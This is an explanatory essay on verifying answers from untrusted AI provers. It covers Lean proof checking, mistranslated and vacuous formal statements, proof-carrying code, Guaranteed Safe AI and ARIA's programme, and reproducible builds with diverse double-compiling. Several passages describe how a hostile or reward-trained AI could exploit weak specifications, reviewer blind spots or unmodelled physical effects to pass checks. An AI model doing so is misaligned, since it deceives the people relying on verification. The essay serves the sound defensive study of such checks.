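A verified checker offers protection that another ordinary checker does not. If con-leche's correctness proof is right, a prover cannot find a false proof that the checking procedure will accept, however long it searches. It would have to attack something the theorem leaves out, such as the runtime, the program that exports the proof, or the screen that shows the result. The fault that Trail of Bits found was of this kind.

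Stored proofs also let people correct mistakes later. When someone finds a bug in the checker, users can update their copies and recheck every earlier proof. This may be enough for a theorem in a library, but people who have already acted on a false answer will learn that they were deceived only after the fact.

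## Does the formal statement say what was asked?

A sound checker guarantees that an accepted proof establishes a given formal statement. Premise 1 of the proposal is that this statement expresses the question the asker meant. This premise should be easiest to satisfy in mathematics, where people define their terms exactly and usually agree on what a theorem means. Even there, experts and AI systems regularly write formal statements that differ from the intended theorem.

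This difference is the specification gap, and no checker can close it. A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, but the question the asker meant is informal, either a thought or an English sentence that relies on what readers already know about the subject. The asker could formalize the question again and have the checker compare the two versions, but the second might contain the same mistake as the first.

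Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that faithful translation into a formal language is in general harder than Turing's problem of deciding whether a program stops, because the translator has to resolve every ambiguity in the text. Like Turing's result, this applies to a method that must work on every input, so it doesn't rule out translating a particular theorem correctly.

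### False statements and empty ones

In the Xena post, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a mistranslation. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a short Lean statement that seems to say this for all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

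Lean accepts the code because a false statement can still be well formed. If the asker requests a proof of it, no sound checker will accept one, so the asker gets no answer but is not misled. The mistake does more damage if the asker wants to know whether the statement is true. An oracle could then return a valid disproof, and anyone who had not read the formal statement closely would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem was false.

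A statement can also be too weak. Suppose the asker excludes 0 but mistypes another condition, so that n must be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so there can be no counterexample, and a very short proof will pass. Logicians call such a statement vacuous.

In real projects this kind of mistake can be hard to see. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a Lean project on statistical learning theory. The theorem concerns a series of random amounts, such as a gambler's winnings in successive rounds. It requires the game to be fair, meaning that the average winnings in the next round, given everything known beforehand, are zero. By mistake, the code also required each round's winnings to be known before the round began. An amount that is already known and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem covered only games in which the gambler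 never wins or loses. The project later corrected the timing so that the winnings become known only after the round.

A weak statement is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof passes the check and looks like a success. It is also easier to prove than the theorem the asker wanted, so training that rewards accepted proofs may teach an AI system to look for mistakes that weaken the statement.

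### An easier problem than the one intended

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave number 124 to Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic. Within hours it found a solution and wrote a proof in Lean. In a discussion on Lean's chat forum, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Buzzard's first response to the news was that someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right.

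Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But Erdős had published two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version comes from the original 1996 paper. Two collections from 1997 leave out a condition, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswritten it.

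In this case the formal statement matched words that Erdős had published. Erdős himself had left something out when he wrote the question down, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved the omission. It had gone unnoticed for 28 years, and Bloom doubts that many people had seriously thought about the problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* explains that the solved variant was significantly easier, but its headline does not mention this.

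### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 Buzzard set out four questions to ask whenever someone claims that Lean has checked a proof.

1. **"Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?"** Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to read the formal statement, along with any definitions it uses that nobody has reviewed.
2. **"Does the code compile?"** Lean has to process all of it, which may take a powerful machine. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He could confirm that it compiled only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
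3. **"Does the code prove the theorem as stated?"** The proof must not contain placeholders for missing steps or add axioms of its own.
4. **"Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"** Running other kernels on the same proof helps to answer this.

Programs can largely answer the last three questions, but whether the statements match depends on what they mean. The website Artificial Wasteland, whose Lean proofs are the work of AI models, applied the questions to 26 of its own files. The site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file after the site repaired two that no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. However, thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved. The AI agents that compared the pages with the files listed twenty other discrepancies. In most of these, a file proves something about its own definition, while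 the page describes the real thing the definition is supposed to represent.

### The release of 722 papers

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers is a much larger test. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced that the papers came with Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and that more would follow.

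Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, for example, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying code is Corollary 5.4 of that paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself.

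Other mismatches are smaller. Qiu and colleagues found that one Lean version omits the paper's requirement that a geometric object be two-dimensional. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that many of the pairs of papers and Lean code "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

None of this shows that OpenAI misled anyone. It never claimed that the code always proved the main theorem, and Buzzard thinks some formal versions were unfinished. He has no reason to expect the theorems to fail his tests, although nobody has yet applied the tests systematically. The Lean code probably still makes a paper more reliable. Three papers have been retracted because of a sign error, and none came with Lean code. But the reader of a paper that "comes with Lean code" has to find out which of its results the code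 covers.

The same question arose in December, when OpenAI published six papers and a Lean proof meant to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, so Lean did check the most important result.

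### When the written proof differs from the formal one

Even if the formal statement is exactly right, Lean checks only the formal proof, not the accompanying explanation. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The wrong factorization gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

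Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that some solutions "blow up", meaning they stop being smooth after a finite time. At one point OpenAI's written proof controls a function using four more of its derivatives than the result involves, whereas the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the main theorem. They argue that the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, though they do not claim it is wrong.

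An oracle could return a valid formal proof with a faulty explanation. The error would not matter to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but it could mislead someone who learns a method from the explanation and uses it elsewhere.

### Definitions that run to thousands of lines

Buzzard's formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on two lines because its terms are elementary. Other theorems use terms that someone has to define first. Mathlib, which human experts review, contains many such definitions and includes a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It lacks the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. A proposed formal statement of that conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code, and a mistake in any of the definitions could change the statement's meaning.

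The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every such group, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. The file with the formal statement draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

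He considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition admitted groups that don't belong on the list, the theorem would become easier to prove.

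Reviewers do not always have to read all the code behind a formal statement. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the formal version of a theorem about Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, depends on 227 pieces of code. A tool that follows only the pieces affecting the theorem's meaning selects 14 of them for review.

For many theorems, however, nobody has written the definitions needed to state them formally. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, rated how hard it would be to formally state the main results of 207 papers published in this leading journal since 2020. For 40 papers, Mathlib already had all the necessary definitions. For 30, just writing the definitions would be a major research project.

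### How often statements are wrong

Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements for 50 of these papers by hand. Mathematicians with Lean experience then reviewed each statement in depth. Next, the team asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for errors, and people examined their reports. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%) that the human review had missed.

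In another seven cases the formal statement matched the paper, but the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written. One theorem, for example, gives a multiple of log ℓ as the upper limit for a positive quantity, without requiring ℓ to be at least 2. The theorem fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then 0 and a positive quantity can't be 0 or less. Almost all the omissions were trivial to repair, and specialists supply such assumptions without noticing. But a formal statement has to include them, so someone must decide what the author intended.

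A larger collection, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, contained 3,604 formal statements in October 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to faulty ones. That is about 14 corrections per 100 statements, but the share of faulty statements may be different, since some may have needed several corrections and others may still be wrong.

AI translations into formal statements vary widely in accuracy. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that translates whole textbooks. A human expert compared the theorems it used for testing with the originals and found nothing to correct. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a researcher read seven AI translations of statements from research papers. All seven had passed the compiler, but only four were faithful. Of the other three, one left its central definition blank, one stated only half of an "if and only if", and one replaced the relevant probabilities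 with trivial ones. Textbooks usually spell out their assumptions more fully than research papers, which may explain part of the difference. Seven statements are too few for a reliable rate, especially since the researchers chose their AI model because it had succeeded on the papers that produced the four faithful translations.

### Ways to narrow the gap

**Reviewed libraries.** If a statement uses only definitions that experts have already examined, the asker has much less to check. Avigad and colleagues therefore want a comprehensive, high-quality library, and they warn that a poor formal version of existing mathematics is worse than none. But human review is slow, and AI-written libraries are growing without it. Lean Pool, for example, replaces human review with automatic style checks and review by language models. It holds almost 15 million lines, about six times as many as Mathlib.

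Several tools use AI to compare a formal statement with the original. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one that first removes all comments from the code so that they cannot influence the verdict. It then translates the code back into English without access to the original, and compares this translation with the original. *AIProver* (2026) has an AI model match each clause of the original to the part of the code that expresses it, then check the code for conditions that the original does not contain.

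Qiu and colleagues tested how well AI models make such comparisons, using 197 statements from real Lean projects. They had searched the projects' histories for suspected errors, so more than half the statements were faulty. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly but missed about one in five of the faulty ones. With more detailed instructions, it missed about 7% of the faulty ones, but more than a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. These figures depend partly on another AI model, since GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference answers and a person decided the cases it was unsure about.

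Such accuracy helps find honest mistakes. It protects far less well when a hostile oracle proposes the statement, because the oracle can look for an error that the reviewing model overlooks. Several AI reviewers may not solve this. *M2F* warns that they can share the same failures, and does not treat their approval as a guarantee.

**Proving easy consequences.** The asker can also test a statement on cases where the answer is known. Trying a = b = c = 0 exposes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem about fair games should cover a bet of $1 on each toss of a fair coin, but the faulty version does not, because nobody knows the result of a toss in advance. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to run such tests. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) cites a measure called BPF that scores a formal statement by testing its consequences. As with software tests, a failure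 reveals an error, but a statement may pass every test tried and still be wrong.

**Independent formal versions.** Two people can translate the same question separately and then ask for a proof that their versions are equivalent. That equivalence is itself a formal statement, so an untrusted oracle can supply the proof and a kernel can check it. If only one translator forgot to exclude 0, no proof will exist. This method cannot detect a mistake that both people make, or one that was already in the question. For example, the version of problem 124 that Erdős published in 1997 omitted a condition, so two careful translations of it would have agreed and both omitted that condition.

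The asker can also supply the formal statement instead of letting the prover choose it. When Alexeev used Aristotle to write a formal proof for another Erdős problem, number 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Lean's comparator tool similarly takes the statement from the user's trusted file. This is practical when a statement takes a few lines, but for the Hodge conjecture, the asker would first have to write or check more than 10,000 lines of definitions.

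## Proofs about software and the physical world

A program is also a mathematical object. Its code determines what it does on an idealised computer, so an oracle that writes a program can also prove how it behaves there. But people who run the program want to know what a real computer will do and, if the program controls a pump, what will happen to the water.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed a way to run a program safely without trusting whoever wrote it. Their paper *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* applied the method to programs that run inside the kernel, the central part of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In 1997, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* presented it as a general technique with four steps.

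1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the parts of memory that a program may read or change.
2. The supplier writes a program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the code which formula must be true for the program to obey the policy, and checks that the proof establishes this formula.
4. If it does, the computer runs the program at full speed, with no further safety checks.

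For example, a policy might let a program read only a table with entries numbered 0 to 9. The program reads entry i whenever i is less than 10. The formula is then "if i is less than 10, i is between 0 and 9". This is false when i is −1, so the supplier cannot prove it. If the supplier adds a test that i is not negative, the formula becomes true and the proof takes one line.

The recipient needs neither cryptography nor an outside authority, because it doesn't matter who wrote the program or altered it on the way. An altered program that still matches its proof is still safe, and the recipient rejects any program that doesn't match.

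The oracle proposal applies the same arrangement to AI. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes "proof-carrying code completions", in which a language model on a company's server sends code with a proof that the code has some safety property, and the user's much weaker computer checks the proof.

A program can obey a safety policy and still compute the wrong thing. To rule that out, someone has to write down exactly what the program should do, and the proof has to show that the program meets that specification.

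### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an oracle for a program that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that it works. The specification requires only that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. The oracle supplies a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification and its proof passes.

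The asker forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The obvious repairs can fail too, as the list 3, 1, 3 shows:

| What the specification requires besides order | An output that passes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The output is as long as the input and uses only numbers from it | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each number occurs as often in the output as in the input | 1, 3, 3 and no other |

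Even the last version does not limit the running time. A program could meet it by trying arrangements of the list until it finds one in order, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

This is the specification gap again, and it is harder to find in software than in mathematics. Mathematicians have often discussed a theorem for years before anyone formalises it, while the specification of a new program may have been written only an hour ago.

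Developers of AI systems that write verified code have started to screen for empty specifications. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites one such system, AxDafny, which writes programs in the verification language Dafny. AxDafny checks for programs with no stated result, results that are trivially true, and commands that skip the proof. It then uses a language model to look for other kinds of cheating.

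A proof's assumptions can also be false. Security proofs in cryptography usually assume that an attacker cannot solve certain problems. If an attacker finds a way to solve one of them, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the system is secure.

Proofs also need maintenance. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a C cryptographic library with a machine-checked security proof. If its developers change the code or the specification, they may have to update the proofs too.

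### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a project that avoided much of this difficulty by taking its specifications from existing tests. Programmers often test a library (code that other programs use) by "fuzzing" it, which means running a small test program that feeds the library enormous numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs, but it cannot show that none remain.

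Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned fuzz tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 tests in 123 open-source libraries. For each test, Claude proved that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of the test's built-in checks. Fuzzing could never try every input of that size, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

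The theorems are about the compiled programs, the instructions that the processor runs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to patch them before it could prove that the affected programs cannot crash. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of those it could not prove.

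The guarantee holds only if each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor, and if Linux behaves as Anthropic's model of it does. RISC-V is a comparatively simple design, and Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. The proofs also cover only what the tests exercise. A compression library could pass a test that checks only for crashes and still return a damaged file.

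The project took a few weeks, which Anthropic contrasts with the roughly 20 person-years that researchers spent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The original seL4 proof, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C. Proofs clearly take much less work than they did then, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 researchers fully described what the kernel should do and proved that the code does it, while most of the library theorems rule out only certain failures. Unlike the 2009 proof, however, the library proofs do not assume that the compiler is correct.

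Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for the more common x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows why x86 programs are harder to verify. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V setting, 4 of them jumps to another place in the code, while the x86 version has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Zellic's theorem covers a program's run from the moment Linux starts it until it ends. It assumes one specific processor and no outside interference, and it allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins.

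### How well AI systems write verified code

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into a specification, code and a proof. A comparison in *P³* (2026) shows that some benchmarks require the model to write all three parts, while others give it the specification or both the specification and the code.

In Vericoding, one of the largest benchmarks, models must write code for 12,504 specifications and prove that the code meets them. When researchers released it in September 2025, off-the-shelf language models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof has to be written out explicitly. These scores predate most of the 2026 advances in AI mathematics, so they are a poor guide to current models.

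CLEVER, a benchmark in Lean, also requires the model to write the specification. The website ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 study in which Claude produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems. Only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own test, which requires a proof that the new specification is equivalent to a reference version. A specification can fail that test because it is wrong, because the reference is wrong, or because the English description can be read in two ways.

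Models do very well when a program can generate the specifications. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook on software verification and proved each translation correct. The original text defined what "correct" meant for each statement, so nobody had to decide that separately. The models handled 97% of the statements without help. People then solved six of the hardest in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people more than two and a half years of work.

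Most software offers no such reference. *AutoSpec* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks do not systematically test models on real programs written in ordinary languages and mechanically translated for the prover. Some use a language model to translate the program, which may change its meaning. *AutoSpec* instead uses Aeneas, the tool behind the proof checker con-ron, to translate Rust programs into Lean. Verified code remains uncommon outside research. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, writes that it still costs too much for most production software.

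### Bugs beyond the edge of the proof

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with Claude's help. The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the search found two bugs outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every such proof assumes to be correct.

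This result supports the method, since the proofs held everywhere they applied. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their company sells formal verification, so it benefits from this view, but lean-zip fits it well.

Writing the formal model can be the hard part even when the subject is a program. Python has no complete written definition, so in practice the behavior of the program CPython defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November 2026 they had accepted 4,071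 functions, about 16% of the whole. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory.

A theorem about the Lean copy applies to CPython only if the copy is accurate, and the evidence for that is tests and review, not proof. Andrews and Zhang had the original code to work from, but someone who wants a theorem about a river or a virus has to build the model from observations.

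### From programs to the world

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed "provably safe systems", which would extend proof-carrying code to machines. The central device is the "provable contract", secure hardware that permits an action only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. For instance, a DNA synthesis machine might refuse any order that lacks such a proof.

How much a proof achieves depends on the specification. A computer can quickly check a proof that the customer has a valid licence and the sequence is not on the list of banned ones, because these are claims about data. A proof that a molecule will not harm anyone needs a mathematical description of what the molecule does in a human body.

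In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general framework called "Guaranteed Safe AI". It has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
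- **Verifier:** a procedure that provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it fails.

A water tank shows how they fit together. The safety specification is that the water never rises above 200 cm. In the world model, rain raises the level by at most 3 cm a minute, an open valve lowers it by 5 cm a minute, and the sensor is accurate to within 2 cm. An AI system designs a controller that reads the sensor once a minute, opens the valve if the reading is 190 cm or more, and otherwise closes it.

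The proof shows that if the water starts at or below 195 cm, it never rises above 195 cm. If the reading is below 190, the true level is below 192, so a minute later it is still below 195. If the reading is 190 or more, the valve opens and the level falls by at least 2 cm. The level therefore never reaches 200.

### Where the model is wrong

Suppose a storm adds 9 cm in one minute while the water stands at 191.9 cm and the sensor reads 189.9. The valve stays closed, the level reaches 200.9 cm and the tank overflows. Every step of the proof is still valid, but it shows only that the tank in the model cannot overflow, and the real tank no longer behaves like the model.

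The framework allows for probabilities, but they need a basis. If the chance of more than 3 cm of rain in any given minute is at most one in a billion, the chance in a year is at most about 0.05%. But a century of rain records covers only about 53 million minutes, far too few to show directly that something happens less than once in a billion minutes.

Critics think this problem defeats the more ambitious proposals. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to work from. Even with such rules, they say, a proof about a particular place or person would need accurate data about the starting state, which people usually cannot collect. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that one proposal about biology would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker supports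 using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety, and adds that developers who gave up generally capable AI in favour of verified tools could not compete.

Checking that a proof applies is also harder for a physical object than for a program. The recipient of proof-carrying code has the entire program and can check that it is the one the proof describes. If a machine comes with a proof, the recipient has to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it as parts wear out or people tamper with it.

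One reply from proponents is that a world model can set limits wide enough to include the truth, without predicting exactly what will happen. The tank's model, for example, only sets a maximum rainfall. The limits must still be narrow enough to prove something useful. If the model allowed 9 cm of rain every minute, no controller could be proved to prevent an overflow, because the valve removes only 5 cm a minute.

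They also propose a monitor that compares the sensor readings with what the model permits while the system runs. If the two disagree, the monitor hands control to a simpler system with a larger margin of safety. For the tank, that system might shut off the inflow early. The reply is much weaker if the first departure from the model does the damage, as when a laboratory releases an organism that spreads.

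Proponents concede that engineers rarely use formal methods, and that this is some evidence of serious obstacles. But they expect society to face far more powerful adversaries, and AI systems to become far better at mathematics. The proofs of 2026 support the second expectation, so the effort of writing proofs is now a weak objection. AI can help build models too, as the CPython project shows, but a model of a cell also needs measurements that reasoning cannot replace.

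The objection is therefore most serious for living things and societies, and least serious for devices designed to follow simple rules. Even with these devices, a hostile prover can look for physical effects that the model leaves out. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips can change data in neighbouring rows. The usual models of a processor do not include this effect, so a program could come with a valid proof that it never writes outside its own memory and still alter another program's data.

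### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to put the framework into practice, with Dalrymple as its director. Technical Area 1 was to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, and Technical Area 2 was to develop AI systems that could use those tools. Together they were to form a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act in a critical setting only after a proof had passed.

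In November 2025 ARIA cancelled Technical Area 2 while it was choosing whom to fund. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme wanted to develop would soon arrive without it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the agency moved its £18 million model-training budget to the tools. ARIA also said that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

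The work has since moved towards software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He chose such targets partly because results come faster in information technology. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces eight projects, totalling £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove the correctness of software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices.

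ARIA changed course before anyone had tried the full framework on a difficult physical system, and neither of its reasons was that world models had failed, so the change does little to settle the dispute with the critics. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists the programme under a wider research area, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The programme's aims still include balancing energy grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, updated in May 2026.

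## Evidence that people reproduce: experiments, tests and builds

A proof about a water tank is only as reliable as its model of the tank, and for many questions about the world nobody has a good enough model. People can still test an answer without one. If an oracle proposes a recipe for a tougher ceramic, a laboratory can make the ceramic and bend it until it breaks.

Reproduction means that independent people repeat a run, a build or an experiment and get the same result. How much they learn depends on what they repeat. Suppose the first laboratory publishes its measurements of the ceramic and the program that analysed them.

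- **Rerunning the same code** on the same measurements shows that the published figures came from that program and those data. A mistake in the program will produce the same wrong figures every time.
- **Rebuilding from source** shows that the program matches the source code, the text that programmers write and other people can read. Anyone who then looks for mistakes in the source knows that they are examining the right program.
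- **Repeating the experiment independently** tests the claim itself. A second laboratory buys its own powders, fires them in its own furnace and writes its own analysis, so it is unlikely to repeat the first laboratory's mistakes.

Rerunning the check is enough for a formal proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis, because a sound check shows that the formal statement is true, but it is not enough for a claim about ceramics.

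### Building the same program twice

Most people who use a program never see its source code. They download a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source. A dishonest publisher could show harmless source code and distribute a binary that does something else.

Software developers guard against this with reproducible builds. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. The method has four steps.

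1. The publisher fixes the inputs, which include the source code, the compiler and every library the program uses. GitLab's *Reproducible Builds* recommends identifying each one by its exact version number or its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the contents of a file.
2. The publisher removes anything that could vary from one build to the next, such as the time of day, which some tools write into their output.
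3. The publisher builds the program and announces the hash of the result.
4. Other people build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. If even one bit of the program differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ too.

The second step can take a lot of work. *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Russ Cox's team had to remove ten sources of variation from the tools for the programming language Go, including the names of folders on the builder's computer. Since August 2023, the tools have come out identical on every type of computer. Andrew Ayer has independently checked more than 2,672 builds of them, and every one matched.

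Matching hashes show that those tools produce this binary from that source code. If at least one builder is honest, the others cannot have added anything during their own builds. But a match does not show that the source code is good. The sorting program that always returns an empty list would build identically everywhere. A match also does not show that the compiler is trustworthy, because all the builders use the same one.

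### A compiler that hides its own tampering

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the operating system Unix, explained how to corrupt a compiler without leaving a trace in its source code. His compiler had two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that asks users for their passwords, it inserted a back door that let Thompson in. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both additions again.

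The second addition let Thompson delete all the suspicious lines from the compiler's source, because the corrupted binary would still put the corresponding instructions into every later version. According to Bruce Schneier's post *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on an experimental victim. The victim noticed nothing, even when inspecting the finished programs, because the compiler had also rigged the inspection tool.

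Reproducible builds alone do not catch this. If a hundred people all use Thompson's binary to rebuild the compiler from its clean source, they will get a hundred corrupted compilers with matching hashes.

In *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David Wheeler replies by using a second compiler. His method applies to compilers written in the language they compile. Let A be the suspect compiler and S its published source code. People first confirm that compiling S with A gives A again. They then take a compiler T that other people wrote and do the following:

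1. They compile S with T and call the result B. Its instructions will differ from A's, because T translates programs in its own way, but B should behave as S describes.
2. They compile S with B and call the result C.
3. They compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, then A and B are two translations of the same source and must produce the same output when they compile S. A's output is A and B's output is C, so C and A are identical. If A contains Thompson's additions, it has instructions that don't come from S. B was built without them, so C lacks them and doesn't match A.

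T can be slow, old and full of faults, as long as it compiles S correctly and has no hidden trap for S. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) formally proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

If an oracle wrote A, people can choose a T that is older than the oracle, so the oracle had no chance to corrupt it. The oracle could still write source code that looks innocent but triggers a known fault in T. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S or test what it does.

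### Search with an automatic evaluator

Some answers are so easy to test that a program can score millions of them. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes short programs and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. FunSearch then gives the best programs back to the model as examples to improve on. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs.

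One problem given to FunSearch was to find the longest possible list of eight-digit strings, made only of the digits 0, 1 and 2, that contains no forbidden triple. Three strings form a forbidden triple if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The longest list previously known had 496 strings. FunSearch found a program that produces a list of 512.

The score is the length of the list if the list passes a simple check. For any two strings, exactly one third string completes a forbidden triple. The evaluator works out this third string for each of the 130,816 pairs and confirms that it is not on the list. The check is exact, so the list is a certificate that 512 strings are possible, however it was found, but it does not show that 513 are impossible.

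Other evaluators only approximate what people want. Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in its data centres, and scored candidate rules in a simulator that replays past workloads. A high score predicts that a rule will work well in the real data centres. The real evidence for the winning rule came from using it there, where Google reported that it recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

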